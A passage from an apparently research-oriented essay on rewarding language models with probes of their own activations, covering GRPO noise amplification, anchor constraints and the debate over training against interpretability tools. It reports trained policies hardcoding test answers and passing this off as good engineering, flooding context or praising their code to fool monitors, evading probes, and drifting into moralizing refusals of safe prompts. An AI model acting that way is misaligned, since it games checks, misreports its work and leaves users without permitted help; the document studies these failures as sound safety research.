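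Moalla and colleagues reduced the damage with a penalty on how much the features change from the policy that collected the data, h_old, to the policy in training:

P = E ‖h − h_old‖²

The penalty raised feature rank, and performance no longer collapsed in the two Atari games examined most closely. It may suit a reader better than a variance constraint because it limits change without requiring a minimum spread. A linear score can change by no more than the length of w times the length of the change in h, so small changes at the reader's layer produce only small changes in the score. But h_old is updated with every new batch, so 100 score changes of 0.02 in the same direction would still add up to 2. Comparing h with the original network's activations instead would limit the total drift, but it would also restrict what that layer can learn.

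Much of this may not apply to language models, because the networks were small and none were transformers or had normalization layers. Readers refitted to trained language models usually recovered the concept, so in those cases the original readers had failed even though the representation had not collapsed. These results make shrinkage worth monitoring, but they don't suggest that it is the main threat to a self-read reward.

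### Turning noise into rewards

The rewards themselves often saturate. *PAPO* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B trained on rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time. When every answer in a group is right, though, forcing the rewards to vary would mean inventing differences between the answers.

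GRPO comes close to doing this already. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1 unless all the rewards are exactly equal. A unit test often produces exact ties, but a reader hardly ever does. Suppose four honest answers score 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993. Their mean is 0.9915 and their standard deviation is 0.00112, so their advantages are

−1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34

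Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, only the sign of the difference between the scores affects the advantages.

The harm depends on where the tiny differences come from. If they are independent random errors, they push the policy in different directions and partly cancel, so 400 equal steps move it about as far as 20 steps in one direction would. If the reader scores longer answers 0.001 higher, all 400 steps can point the same way, and the policy trains on length as strongly as it would on honesty.

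*ERPO* (2026) argues the opposite, that normalization prevents reward hacking. It reasons that the advantages in a group must sum to zero and have a variance of 1, so the model can only move credit from one token to another. These constraints do limit the size of the advantages, but the swapped scores above also satisfy them while giving all the credit to the lies.

Experiments with image generators support the concern. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and that the division magnified the small differences into what they call an *illusory advantage*. With one reward model, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. They substantially reduced the problem by replacing each image's score with its win rate, the share of other images in the group that a separate model judged worse.

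Win rates would not fix the shop's reward if they came from the same reader. The four honest answers would have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which standardize to the same advantages as before. The improvement for images must therefore depend on the comparison model judging small differences more accurately.

The clearest test of the division itself comes from an independent researcher, Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Language-model agents carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. They earned 10 for success and a small bonus when they predicted their next observation more accurately than the previous one. If every attempt in a group fails, each reward is a constant plus λsᵢ, where sᵢ is the agent's accumulated gain in prediction accuracy and λ is the weight of the bonus. Leaving aside a small penalty for invalid actions, the advantage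 is

λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λ sd(s)) = (sᵢ − s̄) / sd(s)

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight, so a smaller bonus has just as much influence. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. Their predictions had become almost perfect because they kept to situations that were easy to predict. When Wang removed only this division, agents did about as well as those trained without the bonus.

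A program checked each prediction against what the agent observed, so the bonus measured prediction accuracy correctly throughout. The failure came from magnifying a correct but minor signal. Discarding groups in which every attempt fails only partly fixed the problem. A small bonus may also stop a developer's filter from recognizing such groups, because the failed attempts no longer have equal rewards. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines this problem in DAPO.

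### Limiting the amplification

Fel and colleagues limited this effect in their number puzzles. They standardized the internal score within each group of 32 episodes, then multiplied it by

0.4 × min(1, sd of task rewards in the group / sd of task rewards at the start)

If the task rewards had a standard deviation of 0.4 at the start and 0.1 in the current group, the multiplier would be 0.1. The penalty would then vary as much as the task reward in that group, just as it would in a group with the original spread. When the task rewards are all equal, the penalty is zero, so small differences in the internal score can't dominate the update.

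One drawback of this method is that the penalty also vanishes if all 32 episodes open the forbidden file and solve the puzzle on the first attempt. Another is that it needs a task reward to set the scale, and the shop has only the honesty score. The simplest alternative is to omit the division, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes. The four nearly equal scores would then have advantages of at most 0.0015. A developer could instead add a constant such as 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing. The largest advantage among those four answers would fall from 1.34 to 0.015, while scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 would still give advantages of up to 0.96. Standard implementations already add a constant, but the one in Wang's experiments was 0.000001, far too small to help here.

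Even random rewards can change a policy substantially. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses to reward checkpoints saved at different stages of training OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. One checkpoint gained an average of 26.8 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%, mostly because four of its eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. This was the largest average gain among the 12 checkpoints from the same stage of training, and the largest average loss was 11.8 points.

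Mao and colleagues think some random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour that the model can already produce but rarely does. When they replaced the problems with random tokens, accuracy still peaked at 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, accuracy started at 20.5% and never rose above 23%.

A developer who sees honesty improve during training therefore can't assume that the reader caused the improvement. A control run with random rewards, similar to the random-direction penalty in the number puzzles, would help separate the two explanations.

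### Constraining the gap between labelled examples

A constraint can be tied to honesty if it uses labels. The developer could keep a fixed *anchor set* of honest and false answers, score it with the live policy during training, and measure the gap

G = average score of honest anchors − average score of false anchors

If the set contains equal numbers of each, the variance of its scores splits into two parts:

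total variance = variance within each class + (G/2)²

A plain variance constraint accepts variation from either part and ignores the sign of G. An anchor constraint requires the gap itself to stay above some margin m, with the penalty

max(0, m − G)

In the table of four readers, G is 2 for the accurate reader, −2 for the swapped one, and 0 for the other two. With m = 1, their penalties are 0, 3, 1 and 1, so the constraint detects both saturation and decoupling. This works because the labels come from outside the network and do not change when the activations do.

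An average gap can still be misleading. If two honest anchors score 10 and −1 and two false ones both score 0, the gap is 4.5, but the reader ranks only half of the pairs correctly. The developer can prevent this by computing the penalty for each pair of one honest and one false anchor, then averaging over all the pairs. With a margin of 1, the two misranked pairs would each have a penalty of 2, and the average over all four pairs would be 1. Longer activations would not hide the error, because doubling all the scores would double the gap in the wrong direction for each misranked pair.

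Refitting uses the same labels to move the reader towards the network's new representation, whereas the anchor penalty moves the representation back towards the old reader. The penalty has to send gradients into the activations, but those gradients raise the scores of honest anchors and lower those of false ones, rather than raising the score of whatever the policy writes. The network could still satisfy the penalty by learning to recognize the anchor texts, so the developer would need a second labelled set, kept out of training, to check for that.

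Neither set would reveal much about answers unlike those it contains. In the long runs where Fel and colleagues saw answers degenerate into moralizing and refusals, the original reader stayed accurate on 1,000 held-out labelled answers, with an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama. By then, however, Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama only 58%.

A simple average over pairs also weights every ranking error equally, the weakness Shang and colleagues identified in ordinary ranking accuracy. The developer could give more weight to pairs in which the policy is likely to write the false answer, and update those weights as the policy learns.

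### Anchors and a penalty on divergence

A KL penalty uses the original policy, rather than labels, as its reference. It keeps the policy's answers closer to those that the anchors represent, but it does not stop the activations from changing. Suppose one layer starts producing Rh instead of h, where R is a rotation, and the next layer reverses the rotation. Every output probability is unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero, but the reader may now measure friendliness instead of its original concept. An anchor penalty would respond to the rotation immediately.

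The KL penalty in the harmfulness experiments did not keep the original reader accurate when gradients passed through the probe. But the penalty applied only to harmless exchanges, so the result does not show how a penalty on all the policy's answers would have affected the reader's accuracy.

Using both penalties would cover more failures, but rare lies could still go undetected. In the overoptimization example, an anchor set of 500 answers sampled from the original model has only a 39% chance of containing the lie with the honest-sounding opening. Training with β = 0.05 makes that lie about 100 times as common, so a sample of 50 fresh answers from the policy would almost certainly include it. Labelling new answers during training would therefore expose a lie that the larger anchor set could easily miss.

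## Do these designs answer the case against training on a model's internals?

Blocked gradients, frozen copies and anchor sets can all keep a reader usable as a reward for longer. Some critics think a developer shouldn't use a reader in the reward at all, because the developer may also need it to check whether training worked.

### Where the objection comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the objection in 2022 in item 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concludes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

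Both effects can happen at once. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers from the shop's model are lies and the reader catches 18 of them. Training can eliminate those 18 and spread their probability evenly over the other 82 answers without changing any activations. Lies would then make up 2 in 82 answers, or 2.4%, down from 20%. The model would be much more honest, but the reader would catch none of the remaining lies, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that the lying had stopped.

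In item 31 of the same list, Yudkowsky argues that a system that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive people about itself, so observing its behaviour can't rule out deception. This makes the problem worse, because a reading of the internals may then be the only independent evidence, and it stops being independent once the system is trained on it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the argument into a rule in 2025. Developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model produced it or on the technique used to analyse that process. He called breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique", because people use the analysis to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Byrnes quotes both writers in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and calls their argument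 "100% right", but makes an exception for designs that keep beliefs and desires apart.

The case against training on a model's internals doesn't assume that the model intends to hide anything. *The Story So Far* considers a developer who penalizes a model for using a concept, such as race in hiring decisions, while still rewarding it for completing tasks. If the concept helps with those tasks, training can preserve it by rotating it to another direction or spreading it over several. Fel and colleagues call this *circumvention* rather than obfuscation, because gradient descent makes whatever changes still lower the loss.

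### Rewriting and selection

Critics argue that training could rewrite the activations that the reader measures or select outputs that the reader misses. The designs protect much more against rewriting than against selection.

| Design | Can training rewrite the scored activations? | Can training select text that the reader misses? |
|---|---|---|
| Live policy, attached reward | Yes, directly | Yes |
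| Live policy, detached reward | Only as a side effect | Yes |
| Frozen copy | No, although the policy's own activations can drift | Yes |
| Slow copy | Yes, as a delayed side effect | Yes |
| Refitted reader | Yes, but each refit corrects for it if the labels are good | Yes, unless someone labels new kinds of answer |
| Anchor constraint | Yes, but the penalty resists it on the anchor texts | Yes, if the text is unlike the anchors |

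*No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that removing the gradient may slow the exploitation of a probe but can't be expected to prevent it, because reinforcement learning can still select for behavior that exploits the probe. Researchers use reinforcement learning precisely when they have no useful gradient. The essay also argues that the published results look good because the experiments involved very little reinforcement learning.

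The complaint about length has some support, because a short run can look safe simply because the policy never produced a lie that the reader misses. Suppose the reader misses one kind of lie, which appears once in 10,000 answers. A run of 50 updates with 32 answers each samples 1,600 answers and has only a 15% chance of producing that lie even once. A run of 5,000 updates would produce it about 16 times, even if training never made it more common.

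The essay also rejects the claim that a detached reward puts no extra pressure on the activations. A commenter replied with the policy-gradient argument, which holds for a single update, but evasion can still end up partly in the activations. In experiments on evading monitors, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful completions that a probe failed to detect, without sending gradients through the probe. Arike (2026) reports in *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a review of this research, that about 30% of the evasion remained when Gupta and Jenner ran identical completions through the original and trained models. Arike suggests this happened because no honest policy could earn a high reward in that setting.

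The coding experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues did offer an honest alternative, and they show selection happening. Some policies learned to present hardcoding as a virtuous engineering decision. Others put the hardcoded answer where the test would grade it and then admitted to hardcoding, or flooded the context with noise. Their text received low deception scores even when the original model read it, so a frozen copy would have missed them too.

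Stronger KL and probe penalties made honest policies much more likely. With strong enough penalties, honest policies passed the tests as often as policies trained without any incentive to cheat for all four models. Arike explains that the KL penalty helps because the original model rarely writes hardcoded solutions or convoluted excuses for them. That penalty would help less in the shop if the original model often told plain, fluent lies that the reader missed.

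### Is reading internals a special case?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that it is reasonable to research training with model internals. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what people want. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its written reasoning, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why internals should be off limits when behaviour isn't. He thinks internals might also make some goals easier to specify, such as acting well for the right reasons rather than only because the model detects that someone is watching.

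He expects gradient descent to take the easiest route. If a model can do well only by defeating the reader, the reader has to withstand strong pressure. The reader needs less robustness when an honest route is available, because defeating it only has to be harder than taking that route. This fits the contrast between Gupta and Jenner's setting and the coding task. It also means a result from a task with an easy honest solution may not carry over to one where honesty makes it harder to do well.

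A related view is that the harm depends on how easily a network can represent a concept differently without damaging its reasoning. A linear probe for an agent's wish to avoid shutdown might then be a poor reward, because the agent could represent that wish differently and reason just as well. A reader that relies on structure the network needs for other tasks would be harder to evade. The small simulated network trained by Fel and colleagues gives this view some support, since a nonlinear trace of the unwanted feature was useful to the network only when later layers could decode it. But nobody has a general method for measuring how much a language model's reasoning would suffer if it represented a concept such as honesty differently.

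Nanda worries more about frequently retrained probes than fixed ones. He expects frequent retraining to produce representations that are hard to probe at all, whereas a developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one afterward. The evidence for this is mixed. Frequent refitting left only a nonlinear trace in the simulated network, but in the harmfulness experiments, where the reward was detached, the original reader still worked despite refitting after every update.

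Nanda also questions how much would be lost by training on internals. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector. He considers the interpretability results in Anthropic's published safety assessments experimental, and thinks no important conclusion depends on them. His answer weakens the objection for current tools for reading internals, but it doesn't address the worry that companies will get used to training on internals before good tools exist.

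### Keeping one measure out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. He wants developers to have at least one test of what a model is really thinking that they never train on, and adds that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either". Under this rule, the shop's developer could use an honesty probe as a reward if they kept a sufficiently different measure for validation.

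Arike endorses this rule. In his review, he argues that for the use to be acceptable, no gradient should pass through the reader, an honest policy should be easy to find, and the penalties should be strong enough to favour that policy. He also considers frozen scoring and checks on the text useful. On these grounds, he defends the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues, in which the model could earn rewards by correcting errors or admitting uncertainty.

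He thinks probes suit this arrangement better than monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A developer can hold back probes fitted to other layers or other training data, and can fit new ones after training. If training moves a computation out of the written reasoning and into the activations, no monitor of the reasoning will find it.

But leaving a measure out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. In *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against*, Yudelson (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the coding task from Taufeeque and colleagues. Each run penalized the policy using either a probe or another language model that rated how suspicious the answer looked. Yudelson then checked the measures left out of the reward. The probes always read the policy's text through a frozen model, so any decline in their accuracy must have come from changes in the text.

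Training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse at telling cheating from honest code, perhaps more than it affected a second probe. Training against weak language-model monitors also tended to make the probes worse. In one such run, the policy wrote hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This fooled the weak monitors, while a strong monitor rated honest code as suspicious too, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes could no longer tell cheating from honest code at all.

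Yudelson used one model, one task and few runs, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The strong monitors were hard to fool, and training against them seemed to make most of the other measures more accurate. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that a probe and a text monitor are independent just because one reads activations and the other reads words. The activations depend on the text, so a change in the text can mislead both monitors.

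*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes different conditions. Developers would not train a model's capabilities during or after training on its internals, since the model might relearn the bad behaviour in a sneakier form. They would also run their evaluations on the version from before the training on internals, and trust the new version no more than that one. The first condition would rule out the number-puzzle experiment, in which the policy learned to solve puzzles while receiving the internal penalty. Testing the older version preserves the reader's accuracy, but can't reveal a fault that the later training introduced.

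### What a fair test has to measure

A developer who wants to test the objection has to separate changes in the text from changes in the network. Suppose the reader gives these average honesty scores to false answers about the laptop:

| Network that reads the answers | False answers written before training | False answers written after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Trained | 0.35 | 0.70 |

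In these invented figures, the score of a lie rises by 0.50. Changing only the network accounts for 0.15 of the rise, or 30%, and the new text accounts for the other 0.35. In their number-puzzle experiment, Fel and colleagues ran old episodes through trained networks, as in the left column. Yudelson's probes read new text through a frozen network, as in the top row. Either test alone would miss part of the rise. The same four measurements are also needed for honest answers, because a shift that affects every answer's score equally would not change the ranking.

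When the original reader fails, the developer also needs to know whether the information has disappeared or only moved. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, each allowing more of the original monitor to change than the one before.

| Level | What the developer uses | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear reader | The old monitor still works on the tested examples |
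| L2 | A new linear reader at the same layer | The concept is still linearly readable, possibly along another direction |
| L3 | A nonlinear reader at the same layer | The layer still contains the information, possibly in a form that linear readers miss |
| L4 | A reader at another layer | The network still contains the information somewhere |
| L5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The text reveals the concept, whatever the trained network represents |

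If L1 fails and L2 works, the concept has probably moved to another direction, as it did in the harmfulness experiments with an attached gradient. In the image model with LEACE, L1 (an AUROC of 0.44) and L2 both failed at the middle layer, but L3 succeeded. Failure at L1 through L3 suggests that the concept is gone from that layer or that the chosen readers were too weak to find it. Success at L5 doesn't establish that the trained network still represents the concept, because the other model may recognize a lie that the trained network no longer represents as one.

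A refitted reader's success is also easy to overrate, because fitting the reader requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour. The perfect L2 score in the coding task shows only that a developer who already knew about the hardcoding could detect it, which is less than Mowshowitz wants from a monitor.

None of the five levels measures behaviour, so Fel and colleagues evaluate it with evidence other than the training penalty. For the shop, somebody would have to compare a sample of the model's answers with the listings.

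### Disagreements about facts and about conduct

Experiments could settle several of the disputes. Longer runs would show whether models trained with detached rewards eventually find rare lies that the reader misses. Tests on tasks where honesty earns less reward would show how far the results depend on an easy honest policy. Researchers could also measure which monitors fail together across many models, as Yudelson and Arike both intend.

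It is unclear whether companies would keep to the conditions. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* says the company aims to use interpretability to guide what models learn throughout training. Some critics fear that Goodfire will sell such methods to the companies that build the most capable models. Nanda doubted in February that this was Goodfire's main plan, and he expected the engineering work to keep those companies from adopting the methods soon. Commenters disagreed about how much work was needed, and one estimated a few days. Another noted that an ordinary reward model is already much like a linear probe on a network's last layer.

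Mowshowitz's rule is easier to audit, because an auditor only has to find out whether internals entered the training signal. Kokotajlo's rule requires someone to judge which measures are too similar, and Yudelson's results suggest that this is hard to do in advance.

Even an independent measure can become less informative with repeated use. Yudelson recommends checking held-out measures several times during training, but warns that developers may end up optimizing against them. Suppose a measure wrongly passes a dishonest model 10% of the time, and a company retrains after every failure. If the errors are independent and all the models are dishonest, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, even though training never used the measure in a reward or passed a gradient through it. An outside evaluator would need to know about the earlier failures to interpret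 the final pass.
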